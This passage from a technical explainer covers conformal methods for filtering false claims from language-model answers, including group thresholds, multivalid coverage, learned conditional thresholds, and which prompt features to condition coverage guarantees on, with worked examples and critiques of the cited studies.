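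The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as before, except that a new landmark answer is ranked only against the nine landmark answers. Noh and colleagues use this argument to prove the guarantee for claim filters.

The data therefore only need to be exchangeable within each group, as *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out. An operator can check 500 answers about landmarks even if only 2% of users ask about landmarks, as long as the 500 prompts are typical of users' questions on the topic. If every group reaches the target, overall coverage does too, whatever the mix of topics.

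The operator has to fix the grouping rule without looking at the calibration scores and apply it the same way to old and new prompts. The rule can use the model's answer as well as the prompt. One of Noh and colleagues' rules estimates the risk of false claims from the text alone. Long answers, numbers and words such as "always" raise the estimate, and phrases such as "according to" lower it.

For prediction sets, the groups can even depend on the right answer, which is unknown when the prediction is made. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe comparing each candidate answer only with calibration examples for which it was correct. Without this grouping, error rates can differ widely between answers. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) recounts a classification example with an error rate of about 5% overall, but 11.7% on items labelled "5" and under 1% on items labelled "0".

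### Prompts that belong to several groups

A question in Welsh about a rare disease belongs to at least three groups: medical questions, Welsh questions and questions on rare topics. Each group has its own threshold, and the simple recipe has no rule for choosing among them.

When a prompt belongs to several groups, using one group's threshold can break the guarantee for the others. Suppose half of all Welsh prompts are medical, and the Welsh threshold gives 96% coverage on the non-medical half and 84% on the medical half, so 90% overall. Suppose also that the medical threshold is lower, because most medical questions are in English. If the Welsh medical prompts get that threshold instead, their coverage might fall to 70%, which would reduce coverage on all Welsh prompts to 83%.

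The operator could make the groups disjoint by crossing them, so that Welsh medical questions on rare topics form their own group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Crossing the five attributes Liu and Wu used to describe the people in their biographies would give at least 128 combinations. Their calibration set of about 6,800 biographies would leave an average of 53 per combination, and far fewer in the unusual ones. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with 100 calibration examples, 47.8% of fully crossed groups had to use the most cautious threshold possible, compared with 0.1% of the original groups.

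Another option is to use the strictest threshold among all the groups a prompt belongs to. This is safe, because raising a threshold can only remove claims, but it is often stricter than necessary. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) tested this method on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups and found that coverage was well above the target in nearly all of them.

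### Patching the worst group

Jung and colleagues' alternative starts with a rough threshold for every prompt and corrects it repeatedly. In each round, the algorithm finds the group whose coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and shifts the threshold for everyone in that group.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration prompts, a 90% target and a starting threshold of 0.70. The last three columns show how many answers have no false claims after filtering.

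| Prompts | Number | At the start | After the Welsh patch | After the medical patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, general | 600 | 564 | 564 | 564 |
| English, medical | 200 | 172 | 172 | 181 |
| Welsh, general | 150 | 126 | 138 | 138 |
| Welsh, medical | 50 | 38 | 42 | 44 |

Coverage starts at 90% overall, 84% on medical prompts and 82% on Welsh ones. The algorithm multiplies each group's share of the prompts by its squared error. This gives 0.25 × 0.06² = 0.0009 for medical prompts and 0.20 × 0.08² = 0.0013 for Welsh ones, so it patches the Welsh group first. Raising the Welsh threshold by 0.08 brings Welsh coverage to 90%.

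Medical coverage is now 85.6%, and raising the medical threshold by 0.05 brings it to 90%. Welsh medical prompts have received both shifts, so their threshold is 0.83. After this change, Welsh coverage is 91% and overall coverage is 92.7%. If the operator also counts all prompts together as a group, the next patch lowers every prompt's threshold slightly, which pushes medical coverage below the target again. The corrections get smaller as the rounds continue.

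Jung and colleagues' full algorithm, BatchMVP, runs this loop on narrower slices, each consisting of the prompts in one group that currently have the same threshold. After the Welsh patch, it would check medical prompts at 0.70 separately from medical prompts at 0.78. The goal is called multivalid coverage:

P(no retained claim is false | the prompt is in group g and its threshold is t) = 1 − α

for every group g and every threshold t in use. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), each threshold value simply defines another group, made up of the prompts that receive it.

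Including the threshold rules out the trick from the previous section of deleting the whole answer 90% of the time and otherwise leaving it unchanged. A filter that does this meets a 90% target in every group, but its coverage is 100% when its threshold is high and much lower when its threshold is zero, so it isn't multivalid.

The loop has to end because every patch lowers the pinball loss, a penalty that can't go below zero and is smallest when the thresholds are at the right quantile. The proof assumes that conformity scores don't bunch too tightly around one value. The algorithm stops once the remaining error is within a chosen tolerance ε. Coverage in a slice with share s of the prompts can then still miss the target by up to √(ε/s). With ε = 0.0001, that is 5 percentage points for a slice with 4% of prompts and 20 percentage points for one with 0.25%.

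In the simulation with 20 groups, BatchMVP stopped after about 46 rounds on average and came within about one percentage point of the 90% target in every group. A simpler method, which fits the shifts for all groups at once by quantile regression, came even closer. Both methods also worked well on US census data, where the task was to predict incomes and the groups were defined by race and sex. These experiments used large calibration sets (15,000 examples in the simulation) and no language models.

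### Probabilities for claims and coverage for answers

A similar loop can correct the confidence scores of individual claims. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of claims that are true, so that 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are true. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within each group. If only 65% of Welsh medical claims with a score of 0.8 are true, the algorithm changes their score to 0.65 and searches for the next error.

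Calibration differs from coverage because the calibrated probabilities of individual claims don't determine how often a whole answer is correct. Suppose a filtered answer has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if all ten always occur together. Coverage measures how often the whole answer is correct, but a reader can't tell from it which claim to doubt.

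Liu and Wu tested both kinds of correction on biographies of 8,541 people. They took the names from a dataset of real Google queries, using each query's short answer and accompanying Wikipedia article. They grouped people by nationality, sex or gender, whether they play professional sport, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties they have in Wikidata, a structured companion to Wikipedia. The number of properties is a rough measure of how much information about a person exists online. Liu and Wu formed groups from single attributes and pairs of attributes, then dropped those with less than 5% of the test set, which left 77 overlapping groups.

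The gains for single claims were large. With Llama 2, ordinary calibration left a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 1.5 percentage points over the whole dataset but 24 points in the worst group. Adding group membership to the calibration model cut the worst group's error to about 8 points. The five groups that improved most all consisted of people with little information in Wikidata (fewer than 25 properties).

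Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, grouped prompts by similarity and by a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about them. They report that correcting confidence scores by group substantially improved calibration and accuracy on several question-answering datasets. But Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups already, although correcting by group can help large language models.

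Liu and Wu's gains were smaller for whole answers. They used a variant of the patching loop that replaces a group's threshold instead of shifting it, so a later patch can undo an earlier one for people in both groups. At a 90% target on Llama 2's biographies, the average coverage error fell from 3.3 points to 1.8 in the five groups that improved most and rose from 2.3 to 2.9 in the five that worsened most.

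Chance accounts for much of an error that small. The smallest groups had about 85 test biographies, and even if true coverage for a group of that size were exactly 90%, its measured coverage in a single split would miss the target by about 2.6 points on average. A filter that sets thresholds by quantile regression on the claim scores had a larger error. With Mistral, its coverage for people with few Wikidata properties was off by 6.6 points, and adding group membership cut that to 1.2 points.

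The two results may differ because there are far more claims than biographies. Llama 2's biographies contained 206,620 claims, but each biography supplies only one conformity score. When Liu and Wu repeated the whole-answer experiment with only 683 people, group information made almost no difference.

### One calibration set or an average over many

Like the guarantee for a single threshold, the Mondrian guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and coverage varies more around that average in small groups. If a group has 99 checked answers and the target is 90%, its coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points across calibration sets and is below 87% in about one set in six. With 24 such groups, about four would be below 87%, and the operator wouldn't know which.

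Noh and colleagues divided answers into 24 groups. Over 100 repetitions, each group's coverage averaged close to the target but varied widely from one repetition to the next.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee, like Quach and colleagues', holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, though coverage is only approximately on target. This is closer to what an operator who calibrates once wants to know, but the proven bounds are very loose. With the simulation's 20 groups, 15,000 calibration examples and 46 rounds, their formula's bound on the error exceeds 1 whatever the tolerance, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that the method works at realistic sample sizes comes from the experiments.

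### Group thresholds with several models' scores

Noh and colleagues' method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), combines Mondrian thresholds with a different way of scoring answers. It sorts an answer's claims from most to least likely to be true and multiplies their probabilities one at a time. For the bridge answer, the running products are 0.95, 0.84, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.13. If the group's threshold is 0.50, the filter keeps the first three claims, because the fourth would bring the product below 0.50.

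If the scores were exact probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the chance that everything kept is true. In this example it is 62%, above the threshold, so the filter also keeps the fourth claim in a random 56% of runs. This lowers the chance to exactly 50% and keeps more text, but the same answer may be filtered differently on another run. Real scores aren't exact, so the threshold is set using the calibration answers in the prompt's group, and the coverage guarantee holds however poor the scores are.

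MACI prompts three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and takes a weighted average. The models often flag different false claims, so combining them catches more. MACI chooses the weights separately for each group, using data kept apart from the calibration set. It minimises the share of false claims that get through while requiring that most true claims are kept.

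The proof uses the usual rank with its "+1", but the printed algorithm omits the "+1". For a group with 20 calibration answers and a 90% target, the algorithm would select the 18th smallest score instead of the 19th and guarantee only 18/21, or about 86%.

Noh and colleagues tested MACI on medical answers, on biographies from Cherian and colleagues' dataset, and on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions whose answers experts had checked. They used 2,000 answers from each, 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. At a 90% target, MACI kept 50% of claims in the medical answers and 25% in the biographies, compared with 2% and 1% for a single threshold. On ExpertQA the overall figures were much closer, at 15% for MACI and 13% for a single threshold.

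In the biographies, the single threshold again had its lowest coverage for little-known people. At an 80% target, its coverage was 74% for people with few page views and 85% for those with many. At a 90% target, MACI's coverage was about 91% for both groups.

Noh and colleagues also ran MACI on the same frequency scores as the other methods, to see how much the extra models contribute. The table shows the results for medical answers at an 80% target, grouped by estimated risk of false claims. Cherian and colleagues' method uses a learned function to adjust the threshold for each prompt.

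| Risk group | Single threshold: coverage, retention | Cherian and colleagues: coverage, retention | MACI without extra models: coverage, retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84%, 7% | 83%, 68% | 82%, 70% |
| Medium | 83%, 6% | 81%, 66% | 81%, 71% |
| High | 73%, 6% | 78%, 43% | 81%, 58% |

Group thresholds explain the even coverage in the last column, but not most of the difference in retention. In the low-risk group, the single threshold keeps 7% of claims and MACI keeps 70%, with nearly the same coverage. Noh and colleagues attribute this gap to scoring an answer by its most confident false claim. But Cherian and colleagues' method does that too and keeps 68%, so the single-threshold baseline seems unusually weak here. Cherian and colleagues' method is a more informative comparison, and MACI's clearest advantage over it is in the high-risk group. Adding the three models' scores raised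 MACI's retention to 78% in the low-risk group and 64% in the high-risk group, and left it about the same in the medium-risk group.

Noh and colleagues also compared MACI with a multivalid filter on the biographies. At an 80% target, both had about the right coverage in each risk group, but the multivalid filter kept only 3% to 11% of claims, while MACI kept 40% to 45%. They attribute this to the stricter multivalid requirement. But the single threshold, which has no such requirement, kept only 2% in the same groups, and Liu and Wu found that multivalid and ordinary filters kept about the same number of claims. Noh and colleagues' risk groups also didn't overlap, so their experiment didn't test the overlapping groups that multivalid methods were designed for.

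## How can the threshold be learned from the prompt?

When each group has its own threshold, the threshold jumps at the boundary between groups. If an operator divides biographies at 1,000 page views, a person with 990 views gets a different threshold from a person with 1,010, although the model probably knows a similar amount about both. The threshold could instead change gradually with a feature of the prompt, such as the number of page views. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to learn such a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any distribution and any amount of data. The claim filter from Cherian and colleagues, the same three researchers, uses this method.

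### Pointwise coverage as a list of averages

Let Z be 1 if a filtered answer meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every prompt if and only if

E( f(X) × (Z − (1 − α)) ) = 0 for every function f of the prompt,

where E is the average over everything random, including the calibration set. (Strictly, f has to be measurable, which excludes only pathological functions.)

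The function f gives each prompt a weight. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation requires marginal coverage to be on target. If f is 1 for prompts about landmarks and 0 for all others, it requires coverage on landmarks to be on target. If coverage is on target at every prompt, the equation holds for every f. If coverage falls short on some set of prompts, the equation fails for the f that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere, because the average is negative.

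Requiring the equation for every f is therefore the same as requiring pointwise coverage, which makes the output almost useless. Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen set of functions, called the function class. This class usually consists of every weighted sum β₁φ₁ + … + β_dφ_d of d features of the prompt, φ₁ to φ_d. If the equation holds for each feature, it holds for all of these sums, so the operator only has to satisfy d equations.

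Suppose the features are the constant 1 and a popularity score v. The first equation puts overall coverage on target. The second puts coverage on target when each prompt counts in proportion to v. Together they ensure that success isn't correlated with popularity, which is weaker than having the target coverage at each level of popularity. For example, let v be 0, 1 or 2 equally often, with coverage of 85%, 100% and 85%. Overall coverage is 90%, and so is coverage weighted by v:

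(0 × 85% + 1 × 100% + 2 × 85%) / 3 = 90%.

Both equations hold at a 90% target, yet two thirds of the prompts have coverage below 90%. Adding v² as a third feature would rule this case out, because coverage weighted by v² is only 88%.

### Fitting a quantile with a trial score

To satisfy these equations, the method uses the pinball loss. For a threshold θ and a conformity score S, the loss is

(1 − α) × (S − θ) if S ≥ θ,
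α × (θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.2, the loss is 0.08 for a threshold that is 0.1 too low and 0.02 for one that is 0.1 too high. Raising the threshold slightly increases the loss by α per unit for each score below it and reduces it by 1 − α per unit for each score above it. These effects balance when a fraction 1 − α of the scores lies below the threshold, so minimising the total loss gives the quantile the filter needs.

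Quantile regression replaces the single threshold θ with a function g of the prompt's features and chooses the β values that minimise the total loss. An operator could fit g to the calibration answers and then apply it to new prompts, as Jung and colleagues' simpler method for overlapping groups does. But g fits the calibration scores better than new ones, and the gap widens as the number of features grows. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage was clearly too low with one feature for every 10 or 20 calibration examples.

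Their solution is to include the new prompt in the fit. Its conformity score is unknown, so the method tries out a value s. Let g_s be the function in the class that minimises the total pinball loss over the n calibration scores and the trial score s. The trial score passes if it is at or below the fitted threshold for the new prompt, and the filter's cutoff is the highest score that passes:

τ(x) = sup { s : s ≤ g_s(x) }.

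To see why this works, suppose the trial score happens to be the new answer's true conformity score. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of any f in the class to g can't lower the loss. This change raises the loss by αf(Xᵢ) for each score below the fitted function and lowers it by (1 − α)f(Xᵢ) for each score above. If no score lies exactly on the fitted function, these changes must cancel, which gives

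Σ f(Xᵢ) × (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum covers all n + 1 prompts and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Weighted coverage over the n + 1 prompts is therefore exactly on target.

Because the fit treats all n + 1 prompts alike, including the new one, and the prompts are exchangeable, each makes the same expected contribution to the sum. The new prompt's expected contribution must therefore be zero. The method doesn't require knowing the true score, because if that score would pass its own trial, it lies at or below the cutoff.

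The fitted function usually passes exactly through about d of the scores. These scores count as covered, so coverage can be slightly above the target.

### Single and group thresholds as special cases

If the class contains only constants, the method gives the ordinary single threshold. With the nine invented prompts from the first worked example and α = 0.2, adding the trial score makes ten scores, and the lowest threshold that minimises the loss is the eighth smallest. A trial score of 0.65 passes because it is itself the eighth smallest, while 0.75 fails because it is the ninth smallest and exceeds the eighth, 0.71. The highest score that passes is 0.71, the same threshold as before.

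To set a separate threshold for each topic, the regression uses one indicator feature per topic, equal to 1 for prompts on that topic and 0 for the rest. The regression then splits into one fit per topic, and the trial score affects only the fit for the new prompt's topic. In the example with films and landmarks, the cutoffs are again 0.41 and 0.83.

Indicators can also overlap. A Welsh medical prompt's threshold is then the sum of a Welsh term, a medical term and a term for all prompts, which the regression fits together. For a group that makes up a share p of the prompts, the theorem gives

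1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1)p).

With three groups, 1,000 calibration prompts and a group share of 20%, coverage is at most 1.5 points above the target. With Liu and Wu's 77 groups, about 6,800 calibration biographies and a share of 5%, it can be up to about 23 points above. At a 90% target, that upper bound exceeds 100% and is therefore useless, though the lower bound still holds.

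The upper bound also assumes that conformity scores vary continuously. Claim filters can violate this because all answers without a false claim have the same lowest score.

Like the guarantee for a single threshold, this one holds on average over calibration sets. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that their method's coverage stayed close to the target from one calibration set to the next, but they don't prove a high-probability guarantee like the one from Jung and colleagues.

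### Computing and randomising the cutoff

The method can't refit the regression for every possible trial score, so Gibbs and colleagues use the regression's dual, an equivalent optimisation problem that gives each prompt a number η. η is −α if the prompt's score is below the fitted function, 1 − α if it is above, and between the two if it equals the function. They prove that the new prompt's η never falls as the trial score rises, so a binary search can find the highest trial score for which η is below 1 − α.

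For a class built from a few features, a faster method fits the regression once on the calibration set and updates it for each new prompt. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the optimisation for each new example can still take a lot of computation, and turns to thresholds that need no refitting.

A randomised version removes the small excess in coverage. It draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and uses the highest trial score for which η is at most U.

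For the nine invented prompts at α = 0.25, the rank to look up is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8. The ordinary threshold is therefore the eighth smallest calibration score, 0.71, and coverage is 80% instead of 75%. When the trial score is the eighth smallest of the ten, its η is 0.25, and U is at least that high half of the time. The randomised cutoff is therefore 0.71 half of the time and 0.58, the seventh smallest calibration score, the other half. Coverage is 80% with the first cutoff and 70% with the second, so it averages exactly 75%.

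The chance that U is at least η is 1 − α − η, so the new prompt's coverage is the target minus η. The optimal solution makes the sum of f(Xᵢ)ηᵢ zero for every f in the class. By exchangeability, the expected difference between the new prompt's coverage and the target, weighted by f, is also zero, even when scores are tied.

Cherian and colleagues prefer this version for claim filtering because its cutoff is never higher than the ordinary one and the filter deletes less. One drawback, shared with MACI, is that filtering the same answer twice can give different results.

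### Too many features

If the class has at least n + 1 independent features, the fitted function can match every score, including any trial score. Every trial score is then accepted, so there is no highest accepted score and the filter deletes everything. The theorems on pointwise coverage predict the same outcome.

For very flexible classes of functions, Gibbs and colleagues penalize complicated ones. The penalty prevents the fitted function from passing through every score, but coverage then misses the target under some weightings. They show how to estimate the size of this error from the fitted function alone.

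They tested this by predicting crime rates in US communities from demographic data, penalising every feature except those for racial composition. Coverage was on target when they weighted communities by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. The estimates also showed that coverage would be too low in communities with many older residents and too high in those with high median incomes. A language model's operator could use such estimates to find the topics on which a filter is likely to fall short of its target coverage.

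### Biographies after the repair

Cherian and colleagues compared the learned threshold with a single threshold on their GPT-3.5-Turbo biographies, again allowing up to three false claims. With the learned threshold, coverage was close to the target regardless of how many views the person's Wikipedia page had. To do this, the filter deleted more from biographies of little-known people and less from those of famous people.

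The results again appear only in a chart, so the remaining error in each group is hard to judge. The smallest group, people with fewer than 100 page views, had only about 90 calibration biographies per trial. The experiment also measured how evenly coverage held across page views, a variable the method could use. It doesn't show whether coverage was even between, say, scientists and athletes with the same number of page views.

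### Dividing scores by a predicted quantile

Rubashevskii and colleagues also learn a threshold from the prompt, but they calibrate it with a single number. Their scores measure uncertainty rather than confidence.

The method divides the data into three parts. It uses the first 30% to find the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim in each answer, since a threshold at or above that score lets an error through. A small neural network learns to predict a lower quantile of this score from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. With an 80% target, about 80% of answers to similar prompts should have all their false claims score above the predicted quantile.

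They divide each answer's score in the next 40% by the network's prediction and use the ordinary conformal rank to find one threshold for these ratios. They test on the last 30%. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for a prompt about a landmark and 0.50 for one about an invention, and the calibrated threshold is 0.9. The filter multiplies each prediction by 0.9, so it keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.18 in the first answer and 0.45 in the second.

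If the network predicted the quantile perfectly, dividing by its prediction would put all prompts on the same scale, and coverage would be close to the target for each of them. The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, for any positive prediction function fitted on separate data. This guarantee would hold even for a network that had learned nothing, so the evidence for more even coverage across prompts comes entirely from experiments.

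The table compares four methods on the eight everyday subjects at an 80% target, with coverage bias in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral 7B: coverage bias | Mistral 7B: lowest category | Gemma 3 12B: coverage bias | Gemma 3 12B: lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 3.60 | 73.3% | 6.45 | 65.1% |
| Rescaled scores | 0.87 | 79.0% | 0.85 | 77.7% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 1.63 | 80.5% | 2.12 | 81.2% |
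| Separate thresholds | 0.33 | 79.7% | 0.50 | 79.3% |

Rescaling removed most of the unevenness for both models. Unlike the last two methods, it doesn't need category labels, which makes it attractive when nobody has sorted the prompts. But a prompt's embedding probably encodes its broad topic, such as film, so the network may have learned little more than the eight categories. The experiment doesn't test whether rescaling also helps with obscure films.

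Coverage bias makes Cherian and colleagues' method look worse than it is. The method's coverage was above the 80% target in all eight categories for both models, so all of its bias comes from exceeding the target. Rescaling left three or four categories slightly below 80%. On this evidence, an operator who has promised at least 80% coverage in each category would prefer Cherian and colleagues' method, if the extra deletion is acceptable.

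Rubashevskii and colleagues attribute this excess to requiring coverage in every group, which can make thresholds cautious when data are limited. That explanation seems incomplete. The categories don't overlap, so if category indicators are the only features, calibration should give nearly the same result as setting a separate threshold for each category. With 100 calibration answers per category, separate thresholds would exceed the target by less than one percentage point on average. Other parts of the set-up, such as Cherian and colleagues' procedure for improving the claim scores, may explain the rest.

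Measured coverage also varies between splits, which the averages don't show. For a typical category with Mistral, its standard deviation was nearly 6 points with rescaled scores and under 4 with a single threshold. If the variation is roughly normal, a category's measured coverage in any one split misses the target by an average of about 4.6 points with rescaling and 4.5 with a single threshold. For Gemma, the average miss is about 4.7 points with rescaling and 6.9 with a single threshold.

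Some of this is noise from testing on about 90 answers per category, which affects both methods. Still, an operator who calibrates once on this much data may see little improvement in the typical error with Mistral. Rescaling does remove the consistent disadvantage for particular topics, such as landmarks.

### Conditional Factuality Control

Ye and colleagues apply the regression with a trial score to sets of sampled answers and call the result Conditional Factuality Control (CFC). For each calibration question, they record the lowest verifier loss among the correct answers. A set contains a correct answer if the set's loss cutoff is at least this value, so CFC learns the cutoff from the question's estimated difficulty and gives harder questions a higher one.

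The paper reports several variants. The full version returns every answer that meets the cutoff. The truncated version goes through the accepted answers in the order the model produced them and stops at the one with the lowest loss. A third version returns the full set but aims for a slightly stricter target. The paper also tests a learned cutoff that leaves out the trial score. The table gives coverage for all questions and for the worst group.

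| Method | GSM8K, 95% target: all, worst fifth | TriviaQA, 80% target: all, hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 95.1%, 79.9% | 80.0%, 65.1% |
| Learned, no trial score | 94.9%, 88.5% | 79.6%, 76.3% |
| CFC, full | 95.0%, 88.9% | 79.6%, 76.3% |
| CFC, truncated | 94.8%, 88.5% | 76.2%, 65.4% |
| CFC, full, stricter target | 95.2%, 88.8% | 80.1%, 76.3% |

On GSM8K, the learned cutoffs raised coverage in the worst fifth of questions by about 9 points but left it 6 or 7 points below the target. This is consistent with the theorem. The features were the average verifier loss, its square and a constant, so the guarantee covers weights that are quadratic in the loss, which don't include an indicator for the hardest fifth of questions.

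At a 90% target, full CFC raised coverage in the worst fifth from 56.4% to 86.4%. Most of that improvement only undoes harm that the single threshold caused, since the top-ranked answer alone already reached 86.5%.

On TriviaQA, the features divided questions into the same two groups that Ye and colleagues used for testing, so the guarantee should apply to the hard group. At targets of 70% and 75%, full CFC reached 68.9% and 74.1% on that group. At the 80% target, it reached only 76.3%, as did the stricter version and the learned cutoff without a trial score. The most likely explanation is that only about 76% of the hard questions had a correct answer among the samples, in which case no cutoff could do better.

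The proof of CFC's guarantee doesn't account for this limit. It treats "the recorded loss is at or below the cutoff" as equivalent to "the set contains a correct answer". In their simulation, Ye and colleagues record the maximum loss, 1, when no sampled answer is correct. The cutoff can also be 1, in which case the loss is at or below the cutoff even though the set contains no correct answer. The guarantee therefore needs the additional assumption that the samples include a correct answer often enough.

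Truncation causes a separate problem because the theorem applies to the full set, and removing answers can only lower coverage. Truncation discards the correct answer if it comes later in the sample than a wrong answer that the verifier ranks higher. On TriviaQA, truncation lowered overall coverage by 3.4 points and removed nearly all of the improvement in the hard group. On GSM8K, it had very little effect, presumably because the verifier was better at ranking solutions to math problems.

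The results for real questions also give little evidence that the trial score matters. In theory, one extra score should barely change the fit when there are two or three features and a large calibration set, and the learned cutoff without the trial score did almost as well as full CFC. CFC had a much larger advantage in the simulation, with 88.7% in the worst group against 84.3%. But the simulation used 10,000 calibration prompts, so the trial score can't explain a gap of that size unless there were hundreds of features. The two methods probably differed in some other way.

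The stricter version, CFC-PAC, has a theorem titled "PAC conditional coverage" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting cutoff gives coverage of at least 1 − α. "Conditional" refers to the calibration data, and coverage is averaged over all prompts, so the theorem allows hard questions to fail far more often than easy ones.

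To allow for an unlucky calibration set, CFC-PAC lowers the permitted failure rate by a margin proportional to √(log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of calibration prompts. Ye and colleagues state that δ = 0.90 in their simulations, which gives only 10% confidence under their theorem. If they meant 90% confidence, δ should be 0.10 and the margin should be about 4.7 times as large.

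## Which properties of a prompt should the guarantee condition on?

A filter can even out coverage only along the features that the operator gives it, and the theorems provide no method for choosing them. A poor choice can hide low coverage in some groups, as *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) shows in an audit of conformal predictions about the course of Alzheimer's disease. Coverage was on target overall and on average for groups based on sex, age, education and race. But groups at high clinical risk fell 6.1 percentage points short on average. At a 90% target, coverage was 83% for patients who scored above 4 on a standard dementia scale.

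### What makes a variable usable

The operator must be able to compute the variable before anyone checks the model's response, though the variable can depend on the response itself. For medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used the lengths of the prompt and the response, the mean and spread of the claims' confidence scores, and the collection each question came from. A filter can't use a variable based on the reference answer, because a new question doesn't have one. In one of their collections, for example, physicians wrote the reference answers to 201 questions and a language model wrote the rest. The filter can't condition on who wrote the reference answer, even though that may affect the grading.

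The operator must also compute the variable the same way for calibration prompts and new ones. If staff label the calibration prompts by topic and a classifier labels the new ones, "medical" means two different things. Using the classifier for both restores the guarantee, but only for prompts the classifier labels "medical". A medical question that it labels "general" gets the general threshold. A similar problem can arise with popularity if an operator calibrates with page views from January 2023, as Cherian and colleagues did, but uses this week's figures for new prompts. A person who had just made the news would then count as well known, although the model may have learned almost nothing about them.

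Finally, the operator must choose the variable without looking at the calibration outcomes. Suppose there are 200 calibration answers and 20 yes-or-no features unrelated to errors, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. Each feature splits the answers into two halves of about 100. The operator calibrates each half separately at a 90% target and keeps the feature whose two thresholds differ most. On new prompts, coverage will be roughly 86% in the half with the lower threshold and 95% in the other. This gap comes from how the operator chose the feature, since the two groups didn't differ. Recomputing both thresholds on fresh calibration answers would return coverage to about 90% in both halves.

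### The candidates

The table compares the variables used in the studies so far.

| Variable | When it is available | Link to errors | Meaning to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | Before answering, with a classifier | Real, but weak topics differ by model | Clear |
| Data source | Before answering, if the service records it | Indirect | Clear if users know their source |
| Page views | After matching the prompt to an article | Good evidence for biographies | Clear |
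| Prompt length | Before answering | Not measured separately | Slight |
| Response length | After answering | Plausible, since more claims can fail | Slight |
| Embedding | Before answering | Good evidence across broad topics | None without translation |
| Answer entropy | After sampling several answers | Mixed evidence | Moderate: the model's answers disagree |
| Verifier loss | After scoring the answers | Strong, but partly built into the test | Slight |

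Page views come closest to measuring rarity directly, but they measure how popular the subject is, not how rare the question is. A question about a famous physicist's childhood neighbours is obscure even though the physicist's page gets many views. Many prompts, such as a request to compare two tax rules, also have no single matching article.

Conditioning on the data source is convenient in research because every benchmark question comes from a named collection. A deployed system has no such label for a new prompt. The nearest equivalent is the channel the prompt came through, such as a hospital's app or a public website.

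Answer entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers to one question disagree. It can detect difficulty that a topic label misses, but the operator has to pay for the extra samples. It can miss confident errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low entropy. Entropy and verifier loss also change when the operator replaces the model or the verifier, so a question in the hard group may no longer belong there after the replacement.

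### What omitted variables hide

A filter can meet its target on each listed variable separately and still miss it on combinations of them. Here is an invented example with two topics, two difficulty levels and the same number of prompts for each combination of topic and difficulty.

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 90% |

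Each topic and each difficulty level has 90% coverage, but half of all prompts fall in combinations of topic and difficulty with only 80% coverage. This pattern could arise if the model gives low confidence to everything it writes about hard landmarks, so the filter deletes all of it, but makes confident mistakes about easy ones.

With more categories, the hidden failures can be much worse. Suppose there are ten topics and ten difficulty levels, again with cells of equal size. In each topic, coverage could be 0% at one difficulty level and 100% at the other nine, with a different level failing in each topic. Every topic and every difficulty level would still average 90% coverage, even though ten of the hundred cells had none.

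The operator can rule this out by adding an indicator for each combination, but this leaves fewer calibration answers per group. Only the listed combinations are protected, so if language also matters, coverage can still differ between English and Welsh prompts within a combination, even if the guarantee holds for that combination as a whole.

Setting a separate threshold for each combination of variables doesn't always make coverage more even. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports a test on survey data with 12 combinations of race and education. Under a single threshold with a 90% target, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black respondents with a college degree to 92.3% for Asian and other respondents with some college education. Separate thresholds raised the lowest figure to 92.5%, but they also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target, and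 the overall gap widened. The two extreme groups had only about 150 people each, so chance may explain much of the original spread, in which case the separate thresholds were mostly correcting for noise.

Splitting by one variable can even lower coverage for some members of the group it should protect. In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2024) explain this with women who are taller than the population average. People that tall make up a smaller share of women than of the whole population, so a threshold based only on women gives them less weight than a threshold based on everyone. In US medical survey data, Zhang and Candès found that women whose recorded characteristics were more typical of men had lower coverage with separate thresholds for women and men than with one threshold for all.

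The same could happen with language models. A medical question about insurance law may resemble legal questions more than other medical ones. If the legal questions raise the common threshold, a separate medical threshold could be too low for that question.

### Comparing features by experiment

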